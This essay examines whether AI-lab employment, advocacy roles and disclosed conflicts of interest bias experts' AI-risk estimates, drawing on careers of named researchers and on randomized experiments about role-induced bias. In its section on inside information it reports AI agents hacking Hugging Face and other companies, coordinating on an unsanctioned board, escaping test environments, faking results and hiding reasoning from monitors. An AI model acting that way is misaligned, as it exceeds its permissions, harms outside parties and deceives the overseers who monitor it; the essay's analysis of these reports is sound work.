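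Alexander's third reason, that a plot would be bad for business, is the hardest to test. The warnings have created problems for the labs. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would outlaw the product OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build, and Anthropic plans to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. That disclosure is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks for investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Even so, both companies launched new models in September, and Anthropic was still preparing its share sale. Because their products were improving at the same time, nobody can tell from this whether the warnings gained or lost them customers.

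The argument also does not address critics such as Serazio and Seymour, who never alleged a plot. Even if Alexander is right on every point, he has answered only the charge of exaggeration, and a lab employee could instead understate the risk. The employee could have been worried since 2013, share that worry with most academics, harm the company by admitting to a 10% risk, and privately believe the risk is 40%. One of Alexander's stories suggests there was pressure to say less. He quotes a New Yorker report that when an adviser hired by Amodei proposed a coalition to prevent a race, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

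### People who left labs, and people who joined them

Tracking one expert's views through a change of employer removes many of the differences that make groups hard to compare. If lab pay reduces worry about AI risk, experts should become less worried after they join a lab and more worried after they leave.

Hinton left Google to work full-time on raising the alarm, so he must have become worried while Google was paying him. Alexander quotes an estimate by Hinton of 10 to 50%, and Axios gives a more recent one of 10 to 20%. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was reasonable, according to Zeteo. These figures give no sign that his estimate rose after he left Google, though he may not have been answering the same question each time. He gave up a job, but at 75 and with a Turing Award, he had less of a career to risk than a younger researcher would have.

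When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity, according to Alexander, so it is good evidence that he was worried when he left. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. That estimate is harder to interpret, because he now runs an organisation that warns about AI, and Alexander gives no earlier figure for comparison.

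Coxon's worry also came before his resignation. Alexander thinks that leaving Anthropic probably cost Coxon millions of dollars in equity. But Coxon's thread had 173 million views by late September, according to Johnston, and a sceptic could count that audience as a reward. In his former job, he worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, so he had no safety budget to defend.

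Joe Carlsmith moved the other way, joining Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy. His new job was to help design the character of Anthropic's AI system, Claude. Before starting, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, in which he gives a double-digit probability that the technology built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future. He adds that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in this, and that no company should be allowed to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He thought he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median member of Anthropic's staff or leadership.

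He also described how the job might change him. A company can be an echo chamber, he wrote, and people absorb the views around them. A salary or shares could make him less willing to press for anything that hurt the business. He planned to keep talking to people with other views and to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he refused to promise that his opinions would never move towards his colleagues', since his colleagues might be right. This is fair, and it means that either learning or pressure could explain a lower estimate from Carlsmith in a few years. The echo chamber concern also applies to his old employer, a funder whose staff had spent years studying AI risk and which could have shaped his views too.

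Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, and later put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at 50/50. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he warned about superintelligence. The two statements had different conditions, so comparing them cannot reveal a small change in his views, but he did not become reassuring when he returned.

All of these people were worried before they moved, and none is known to have changed their mind because of a new employer. That fits selection better than an incentive effect. But people would naturally report this anyway, since few say that a salary changed their beliefs.

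### Warnings from people who stayed

Some staff who remain at the labs are very worried too. Neel Nanda's estimate, like Hubinger's, is 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view is common among colleagues. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no estimate of the probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would be lucky to avoid all the bad outcomes.

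These people kept their jobs, so it is less clear what they gave up by speaking. Hubinger's chief executive had already put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so Hubinger was not contradicting his boss. Nanda's case is a little stronger, because he spoke in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit that was collecting testimony critical of the labs. Lab staff in Palisade's videos said that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

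Hubinger and Coxon agree that AI could kill everyone, but Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, while Coxon accuses it of acting irresponsibly. If employment has biased either of them, the bias may show more in their judgment of Anthropic than in their estimate of the risk.

The argument about whether worried staff should resign depends on the same question. Alexander opposes a strategy called SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), in which they would leave and go public. He wants to preserve a fallback in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, because both assume that "we are the good guys". Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very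 good reason not to stop.

A policymaker can accept a lab employee's 10% risk estimate and still be sceptical when the same person says which company should be trusted to continue developing AI. The same scepticism can apply when a former employee who now works for a campaign recommends that everyone resign.

### How companies can act differently from their staff

A company can be dishonest even if its employees are honest. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* gives the example of a company that must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. In financial terms, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy. A company that decided on financial grounds alone would therefore take the gamble, even if every employee preferred to lose the market share.

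Selective hiring is one way this could happen without anybody lying. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and job candidates' estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. A company that hired only people who put the risk below 5% would turn away about seven in ten candidates, and its typical employee would put the risk at 2%. All of these employees would be sincere, and individual interviews would reveal nothing wrong. A company could also split facts about a danger among separate teams, or replace anyone who objects, so that potential objectors expect speaking up to achieve nothing. The essay stresses that none of this requires malice, because successful companies tend to pick up habits that protect their profits.

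An OpenAI employee who replied to the essay called one of these mechanisms, selective hiring, "very real", but attributed much of it to the candidates, since many people worried about extinction refuse to join and others leave because of stress. The employee thought secrecy between teams had probably mattered little so far, and said that firings over concern about extinction were rare, while people who felt sidelined often left by choice. The employee also said that people were promoted for work that was obviously useful to the company, so safety researchers did better if their projects also improved the product or prevented an embarrassing failure.

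Another reply said that worried people stay at their company because they believe less responsible people would gain its power if it failed. This could be true of one lab, but it cannot be true of all the many labs whose staff believe it.

The OpenAI employee also guessed that the vast majority of colleagues did not take extinction from AI seriously. Samuel Marks and Wang describe much greater concern at Anthropic. The companies may differ, opinion may have changed between the two accounts, or each person may be describing their own circle. If the OpenAI employee is right, the best-known people at the labs are far more worried than typical staff, and an aggregator who treated them as representative would overstate lab staff's estimate of the risk.

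### Why a few careers prove little

Outsiders hear only about the careers that get publicity. A researcher who resigns with a warning of extinction may reach a hundred million people, while one who stops worrying and takes an ordinary software job gets no public attention. Alexander says dozens of other people left to warn or campaign, but he has no count of those who left for other reasons. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and was among those who publicly backed Coxon in September. Former employees who have said nothing may agree with him or may think the alarm is absurd.

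Employees who stay at a lab and don't speak publicly are the largest group and the hardest to learn about. Working with the technology may have made some less worried, others may have become used to the money, and some may be frightened but not say so. Each case would call for a different correction to a lab employee's risk estimate.

A better test would be to ask people for their estimates before they change jobs and again later. It would need a comparison group, because news about AI can move everyone's estimate. If one person's estimate typically drifted by 0.5 in log-odds over two years, about 16 people who joined labs and 16 similar people who did not would usually be enough to detect a change in the odds by a factor of 1.65 in either direction. Carlsmith's essay already provides a baseline estimate for one of the people who joined a lab.

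## What lab employees know that outsiders do not

Lab employees have a larger stake in their employer's success than most other experts, but they also know things about its models that nobody else does. Discounting their judgments therefore discounts their knowledge as well as their bias. Suppose someone asks in March whether a company will release a model by September that can do a certain task. An employee who has watched an unreleased model do it says 95%, and an academic who can only extrapolate from public models says 40%. Averaging the two in log-odds gives 78%. Giving the employee half the academic's weight because they own shares gives 67%, which is further from the estimate of the only person who has seen the unreleased model.

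### What staff can see

Lab staff can use new models before they are released. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

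Employees may also hear about accidents long before the public does. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers did (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). But staff know only what their tools detect, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

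Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company's safeguards are in use. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, said at a press briefing in September 2026 that labs had not always applied their safeguards to internal models, and that the safety tests they publish may not reflect how they use those models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*, Fortune). OpenAI had admitted that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had admitted that its Claude models were running without their usual monitoring when they hacked three companies. These examples became public only after something had gone wrong, but an employee could have described the missing safeguards beforehand.

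Lab employees also know about their companies' plans. Mills describes a debate at both companies about whether to stop releasing the strongest models and keep them for internal use. A legislator drafting safety rules that apply only when a company releases a model would want to know this, because the rules would not cover a model that the company never released.

### Where inside information stops helping

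These facts are about present models and the conduct of companies, so they are less useful for judging whether anyone can align AI much more intelligent than people. Mills found that some insiders think the control problems are fixable, while others say companies should stop training new models. If people with access to much the same evidence disagree this sharply, the evidence probably does not settle the question.

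One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick them. An outsider could make the same argument without having used an unreleased model. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Outsiders could not have worked this out, so it should change their estimates more than the first claim. Two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, can show that staff are having this debate, but not how many of several thousand employees are worried.

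A hypothetical example shows how far inside information can move an extinction estimate. Suppose extinction requires that AI systems can evade their developers' controls, that nobody finds a lasting fix, and that governments and companies fail to hold back in time. After hearing about internal test results, a listener raises the first probability from 30% to 60%, which doubles the overall estimate. But if experts put the second probability between 5% and 50% and the third between 20% and 80%, their overall estimates can still differ by a factor of 40. Tests of today's models would do little to narrow that range.

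The third probability depends on voters, courts and governments, and lab staff have no special knowledge of these beyond their own employer's plans. Technical understanding does not necessarily help people predict them. Epoch AI's worried forecasters, for instance, predicted several benchmarks better than they predicted public opinion. An aggregator could ask lab staff about the first probability and a broader panel about the other two.

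### What outsiders can learn

Academics without special access can test released models, read the companies' safety reports and study incidents after they become public. This work has produced discoveries such as the hijacked wiki. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But outsiders learn of an incident only if one of them notices it or a company discloses it.

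Outside evaluators learn much more when companies give them internal access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR judged that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In July, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board for several days to coordinate the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders with good access had already recognised this kind of danger.

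Access can also be narrow. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, in for six days to investigate the attack. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents took part between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as within scope. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI said it had withdrawn that model from its own researchers too. METR has since asked that outside experts be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

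The withdrawn model shows that a job at a lab does not guarantee inside information. After July, an OpenAI researcher who had not worked on the investigation may have known less about the attack than METR did. Evaluators sometimes notice things that staff have missed. In an earlier review, METR's questions helped Anthropic discover that its employees had miscommunicated about whether its training methods could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. An employer's name is only a rough guide to what someone has seen, so an aggregator who wants to give extra weight for inside information should ask what each person has seen.

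Evaluators accept restrictions in return for access. In its pilot, METR let companies leave silently at any point and redact non-public information. The companies could not veto the final report, but METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work relies on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A reader of the report replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. So independent evaluators can also filter what they report, and an academic with no access may know less about a lab but be freer to criticise it.

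### The certainty trough

Knowing more about a technology can make a person less certain about it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed this idea while studying how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Guidance engineers and others who produced the official figures knew how much judgment went into them. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures had the fewest doubts, while those alienated from the programme or committed to a rival technology had the most. Plotted against social distance from the work, uncertainty starts fairly high, dips among the committed users and then peaks among the most distant group. MacKenzie called the dip the *certainty trough*.

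If the model applies to AI, researchers who train and test AI systems would doubt the safeguards more than the executives who announce them or the customers who buy the products do. Mills's report offers some evidence of this, since employees at several frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. But workers in many industries say such things about their managers, and the executives might just know more about the company's plans.

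O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports a related hypothesis, that "distance lends enchantment", because they found more uncertainty among the researchers closest to AI. The survey is a weak test of this hypothesis because it doesn't count frontier lab staff separately, so it can't compare people who build the most advanced models with people one step away. The wide range of worries it found also doesn't show uncertainty, since thousands of people could each be sure of a different worry.

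Some of the survey's results point the other way. Only 5% of researchers answered "don't know" to a question about copyright and training data, compared with 25% of the British public. Researchers were also more enthusiastic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. These results could be consistent with MacKenzie's model if much of the public feels alienated from AI, but they are not consistent with the simpler claim about distance. A separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, fits their hypothesis a little better. About 41% of them saw both high risks and high benefits, roughly twice the public's share, although seeing both is not the same as being unsure.

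O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from the sociology that people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. That doesn't follow from the certainty trough. If a researcher trains frontier models and owns shares in the lab, their closeness to the technology is a reason to trust their judgment, and their shares are a reason to doubt it. A proper test would be to ask lab researchers, lab executives, business customers and academics the same question, and to collect a range as well as a best guess from each. If the researchers gave the widest ranges, an aggregator should not assume that they know less than the more confident executives.

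### What staff are free to say

Outsiders can use inside information only if employees can pass it on, and contracts have sometimes prevented this. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff, including Daniel Kokotajlo, to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to end non-disparagement agreements,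 to create anonymous channels to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Of the seven people who signed by name, only Neel Nanda still worked at a frontier lab. All four signatories who then worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

Rules about publicity can have a milder effect. A large company may let employees give interviews only if it trusts them to avoid damaging headlines, and its communications department may insist on editing a podcast before release. An employee who ignores the department's advice will probably lose permission to give interviews well before losing their job. Employees can also choose technical terms that make duller headlines, such as "self-exfiltration" instead of "escaped from the data centre". A listener who hears a safety researcher talk cheerfully about technical progress for two hours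 may wrongly conclude that the researcher isn't very worried.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, first reported on 1 October 2026, may have made its staff more cautious. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It later alleged a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not disclosed the specific reasons.

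The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says she was accused of opening an executive's email. Her joint letter with Korbak and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had accidentally opened a sensitive message. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter says Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders, and it denies that any of the three leaked information about harder-to-monitor models to the press.

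Korbak and colleagues also say that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They have an interest in how people see their case, and nobody has measured the effect. But their former coworkers could become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. An employee who works with outside evaluators knows that three people lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not exactly what they did wrong, so the safest choice is to share less. In July, before the firings, 394 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, but signing with hundreds of colleagues is probably less risky than acting alone to share details of a failed test.

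### Asking in private

If staff avoid alarming statements in public, their published estimates will tend to understate their private ones. Suppose a lab employee believes the risk is 20% but publicly says 10%, while an academic says 5%. Averaging the two public figures in log-odds gives 7.1%, whereas using the employee's real belief would give 10.3%. Counting the employee at half weight worsens the error by lowering the result to 6.3%. Doubling the employee's stated odds would nearly correct the error, but nobody could choose that adjustment without already knowing the size of the gap. Published estimates could also overstate private ones. At a company whose chief executive warns of catastrophe, an employee who thinks the danger is small may gain little by saying so.

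Researchers outside the labs could measure the gap by anonymously asking a random sample of staff for a probability and a range, then comparing the results with what people from the same company say in public. For respondents who don't trust promises of anonymity, the survey could use *randomised response*. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Do you put the risk of extinction above 10%?" Those who get heads say yes whatever they believe, and the rest answer truthfully. If 65% of all answers are yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of staff hold that view. Nobody can tell whether an individual's "yes" came from the coin. The method is less precise than a direct question, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points for 200 respondents, compared with about 6.

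Anonymous questioning would also work for advocates who privately think their campaign overstates the danger, and for academics who depend on a company for data. But a public warning can be credible because the person giving it takes a personal risk, and an anonymous employee could exaggerate to influence a vote in Congress without taking one. Anonymous answers are therefore more useful for learning what a whole workforce thinks than for establishing that a particular test failed.

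Someone who can legally receive evidence of that second kind has to check it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says California law protects employees from being fired for whistleblowing to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not to the press or private organisations. Nolan quotes his view that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have this protection. Companies have legitimate secrets, and Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the OpenAI case concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. An employee who knows about a failed test is therefore legally safer reporting it to a regulator than to METR or a university. A regulator with the power to demand records could then compare the employee's account with the test logs, and would have much less need to guess how much the employee's shares had influenced that account.

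## Randomized experiments on paid roles and on disclosure

An honest person with a stake in the answer can still give a slanted account of the evidence. Comparing lab employees with other experts cannot show how often this happens, because lab employees chose their jobs and the labs chose them. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning people at random to work for one side or the other. The two groups should then start with similar opinions and abilities on average, so a large difference in their later answers probably comes from the role.

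*(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) explains why a randomized experiment on court experts was needed. In field studies, opposing experts who assessed the same sex offenders with the same scales tended to give scores that helped the side that had hired them. Those studies couldn't show whether lawyers had picked experts who already agreed with them or the experts had changed their opinions after taking the job.

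Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would work on capital cases for the defence but not for the prosecution, and they averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 for the 140 who would work for anyone. Selection therefore explains some of the pattern in court, and only random assignment can show whether the role itself also affects experts' judgments.

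Such an experiment can detect bias even when nobody knows the right answer. If two randomly formed groups read the same evidence and one consistently sees more danger, at least one group must be wrong, though the experiment can't show which. An experiment that assigned people to lab and advocacy roles could likewise measure the gap the roles create, but not the true risk.

### Experts who thought they worked for opposite sides

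Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for the experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). The experts took a free course on two risk scales and came back three weeks later to score offenders' files for pay. A retired lawyer briefed them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. Everyone scored the same files, which came from old cases, and only four people guessed that they were being deceived, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

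One of the scales measures psychopathy, and offenders who score 30 or more are usually considered dangerous. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher than those who thought they worked for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which means a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. In 29% of all possible pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, which ordinary disagreement should produce in fewer than 3% of pairs.

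The other scale, the Static-99, leaves less to the expert's judgment. Its scores also differed by side, but the gap was smaller. Leaving less to judgment therefore seems to reduce the bias without removing it, though the two scales also measure different things, which may explain part of the difference.

Murrie's team later sent the experts their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to this bias. People in the public sector named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced ones. Experience and specialty made no difference in the actual scores. AI experts' claims that they are unbiased, or that rival groups are biased, are therefore weak evidence.

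A German experiment found a subtler effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous case of suspected child abuse. Each participant read that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court had hired them. On a scale from 0 to 100, those on the alleged victim's side rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 on average and those on the defence's side at about 20, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. However, when participants listed the facts that had persuaded them most, those working for the defence listed significantly more points against the allegation.

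The letters from the two sides also stressed different facts, so some of this effect may have come from the information rather than from loyalty. People in real jobs also get uneven information, because their colleagues raise some arguments more often than others. If AI experts behave like these participants, a lab employee and an advocate could give a legislator similar probabilities but very different lists of reasons, and averaging the probabilities would not correct the difference in reasons.

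Such effects don't appear every time. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier teams that tried to induce bias with the same letters in similar cases, and only one succeeded.

A study of auditors came closer to ordinary employment. In the first experiment in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), 139 professional auditors judged five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and half read that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor, a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. They also valued the company more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

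These auditors had nothing to gain from approving the accounts, because no client existed. They also had reasons to be careful, since the consent form included the title "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice. A real client might have influenced them more, but an 8-point difference among 130 usable responses is small enough that a repeat of the experiment could find a much smaller one.

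### Bias within an hour

Roles can affect predictions quickly. In *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students in a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. In each group of three, one student argued for the government, one argued for the defendant, and one played a judge. The students then predicted anonymously how the real court would rule, most of them less than an hour after learning their role. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of the judges.

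Spamann points out that a 30-point gap could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased. Perhaps 20% would always have backed the government, 50% would always have backed the defendant, and the remaining 30% backed whichever side they were assigned. Someone averaging the judgments of a large group could still correct for the overall shift, but a legislator listening to one witness would not know whether that witness's role had changed their judgment.

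Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues found similar effects in negotiations. In their standard experiment, an injured motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000. Participants take one side, read the same 27 pages of evidence, and guess what a judge awarded. In early versions, people on the motorcyclist's side guessed almost twice as much as those on the driver's side. Babcock and Loewenstein review this work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) and conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and can prevent a settlement.

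One version of the experiment, described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), tested when the bias arises by varying when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the evidence, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The experimenters expected less bias in the second group because they thought people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Participants who learned their role first again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original, and one of the statistical tests favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication a success.

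If the timing matters, someone who studied AI risk before choosing an employer should be less affected than someone who first learned about it at work. Dario Amodei and Joe Carlsmith thought about the risk long before joining their present company, whereas an engineer hired from another industry may first hear the arguments in the company's training.

Debaters can also persuade themselves. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international competitions where organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters became more likely to believe facts that supported their side, and more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides. AI experts also argue in public and hear their opponents' best points, but this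 may not be enough to undo the effect of having a side.

Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, repeated a well-known experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and did not find the original effect. The experiment did not assign people to represent a side, so this finding doesn't directly contradict the results above, but it is a reason for caution about all of them.

### Paying for accuracy, and other remedies

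Economists often assume that people can drop a biased view when it pays them to be right. Moore and colleagues tested this in two further experiments, each with 112 people in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a fictional company. The agents first advised their clients and then gave the experimenter a private valuation. An agent earned an extra $3 if this valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the average valuation from a panel of professors.

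In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. This $7.8 million gap was as large as the gap in what they told their clients, so the agents seem to have believed their own advice. An anonymous survey of lab staff could therefore remove the filter on what they report without removing the effect of incentives on what they believe.

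The agents knew that their roles had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had added $0.89 million to their valuations, and buyers' agents thought theirs had taken off $0.13 million. Together these estimates account for about an eighth of the gap. In the second experiment, agents' estimates of their bias accounted for about a third of the $5.2 million private gap. If an aggregator asked experts to correct for their employers' influence themselves, the experts would probably correct too little.

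Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped their client would reward them afterwards. The pay scheme had no detectable effect on the private valuations, and even agents on a fixed fee were biased. Moore and colleagues suggest that answering to someone with a clear preference matters more than money.

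This is uncomfortable for advocates and academics, who may own no equity but still answer to donors, colleagues or department heads. But the experiment gives little reassurance about lab equity. It had only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, and the bonus was 50 cents for each $1 million on the price. Shares worth several million dollars could have an effect that this experiment could not have detected.

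Small rewards for accuracy might also be too weak to overcome bias. In the debating experiment, however, multiplying the reward by ten made no difference to the result. Other remedies have a mixed record:

| Remedy | Where researchers tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder to answer as a neutral observer | Spamann | 26-point gap with the reminder, 31 without; no detectable effect |
| A warning about the bias | Babcock and Loewenstein | No effect; people expected only their opponents to be biased |
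| A grid comparing each fact with each hypothesis | Otzipka and Volbert | No detectable effect on ratings or choice of evidence |
| Listing the weaknesses in one's own case | The motorcycle lawsuit | Gap between the two sides fell from $21,783 to $4,676 |
| Estimating each part of a probability calculation separately | An experiment by Mark Schweizer (2018) that Spamann cites | Bias disappeared |

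*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports the experiment on listing weaknesses. It used 98 business students, who earned money or course credit for guessing the judge's award accurately. Of the pairs who had listed their own weaknesses, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. With 49 pairs, listing weaknesses could plausibly have narrowed the gap between the two sides' guesses by anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. The instructions told participants that judges often disappoint people who ignore their weaknesses, so some may have adjusted their guesses to please the experimenters. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms.

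A similar remedy, asking people to consider information both for and against a witness, did not reduce bias in one of the German-style credibility experiments. That instruction may be easier to follow without effort than an instruction to write down the best points against oneself.

For AI risk, forecasters could ask a lab employee to list the strongest reasons why the company's safeguards might fail, and an advocate to list the strongest reasons why they might work. An academic who has published a theory of AI risk could list the evidence against it. All three could then give a separate estimate for each step towards catastrophe. This would take little effort, and readers could check the separate estimates even if the exercise failed to remove the bias. Nobody would need to know in advance which way each group leans.

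### When advisers admit a conflict of interest

Organisations often respond to conflicts of interest by making experts disclose them, in the hope that listeners will correct for the bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether listeners do. Some participants estimated the value of coins in jars that they could see only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accuracy. Advisers who could study the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Of the estimators whose advisers were paid for high estimates, only some knew about it.

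| What the adviser's pay rewarded | Average advice | Average estimate | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | About $16 | About $14 | $2 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 | $3 |
| High estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 | $6 |

Disclosure made the estimators more suspicious, and they subtracted twice as much from the advice as those who had not been told of the conflict. But the advisers also exaggerated more, so the final estimates rose. Advisers with a disclosed conflict gave advice about $8 higher than advisers paid for accuracy, while estimators subtracted only about $4 more.

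Cain and colleagues give two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may feel that a warned listener has no right to complain, and they may expect the listener to discount their advice and so inflate it further to compensate. The second reason is also why the legislator in Crawford and Sobel's model could not trust an adviser's exact figures. The legislator in that model subtracts the right amount to correct for the exaggeration, but the people looking at the jars did not.

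In a doctoral dissertation on disclosure, Cain suggests that some organisational settings may make these problems worse and others may ease them. The setting probably matters for AI too. A campaigner testifying to a legislature wants to influence the audience and may exaggerate to offset its scepticism. A question about employment in an anonymous survey gives a researcher much less reason to exaggerate. Recording affiliation in a survey therefore seems safer than announcing it before a speech, although the coin experiment didn't compare the two.

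The estimators also knew which way their advisers would lean, an advantage that people judging AI warnings lack. If people correct only half as much as they should when the direction of the bias is obvious, an affiliation label alone is unlikely to produce the right correction when critics disagree about the direction.

### When listeners correct the wrong thing

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, found that disclosure can also make people distrust good evidence. They sent American internists summaries of invented drug trials of high, medium or low rigour, and 269 replied. They randomly assigned each summary one of three funding disclosures: a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or none.

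The physicians noticed the differences in rigour and were more willing to prescribe drugs from better trials. Funding also affected their judgment. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were about half as high after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, so a physician with a 50% chance of prescribing it after the NIH trial would have about a 34% chance after the industry-funded one. The penalty for industry funding was similar at every level of rigour.

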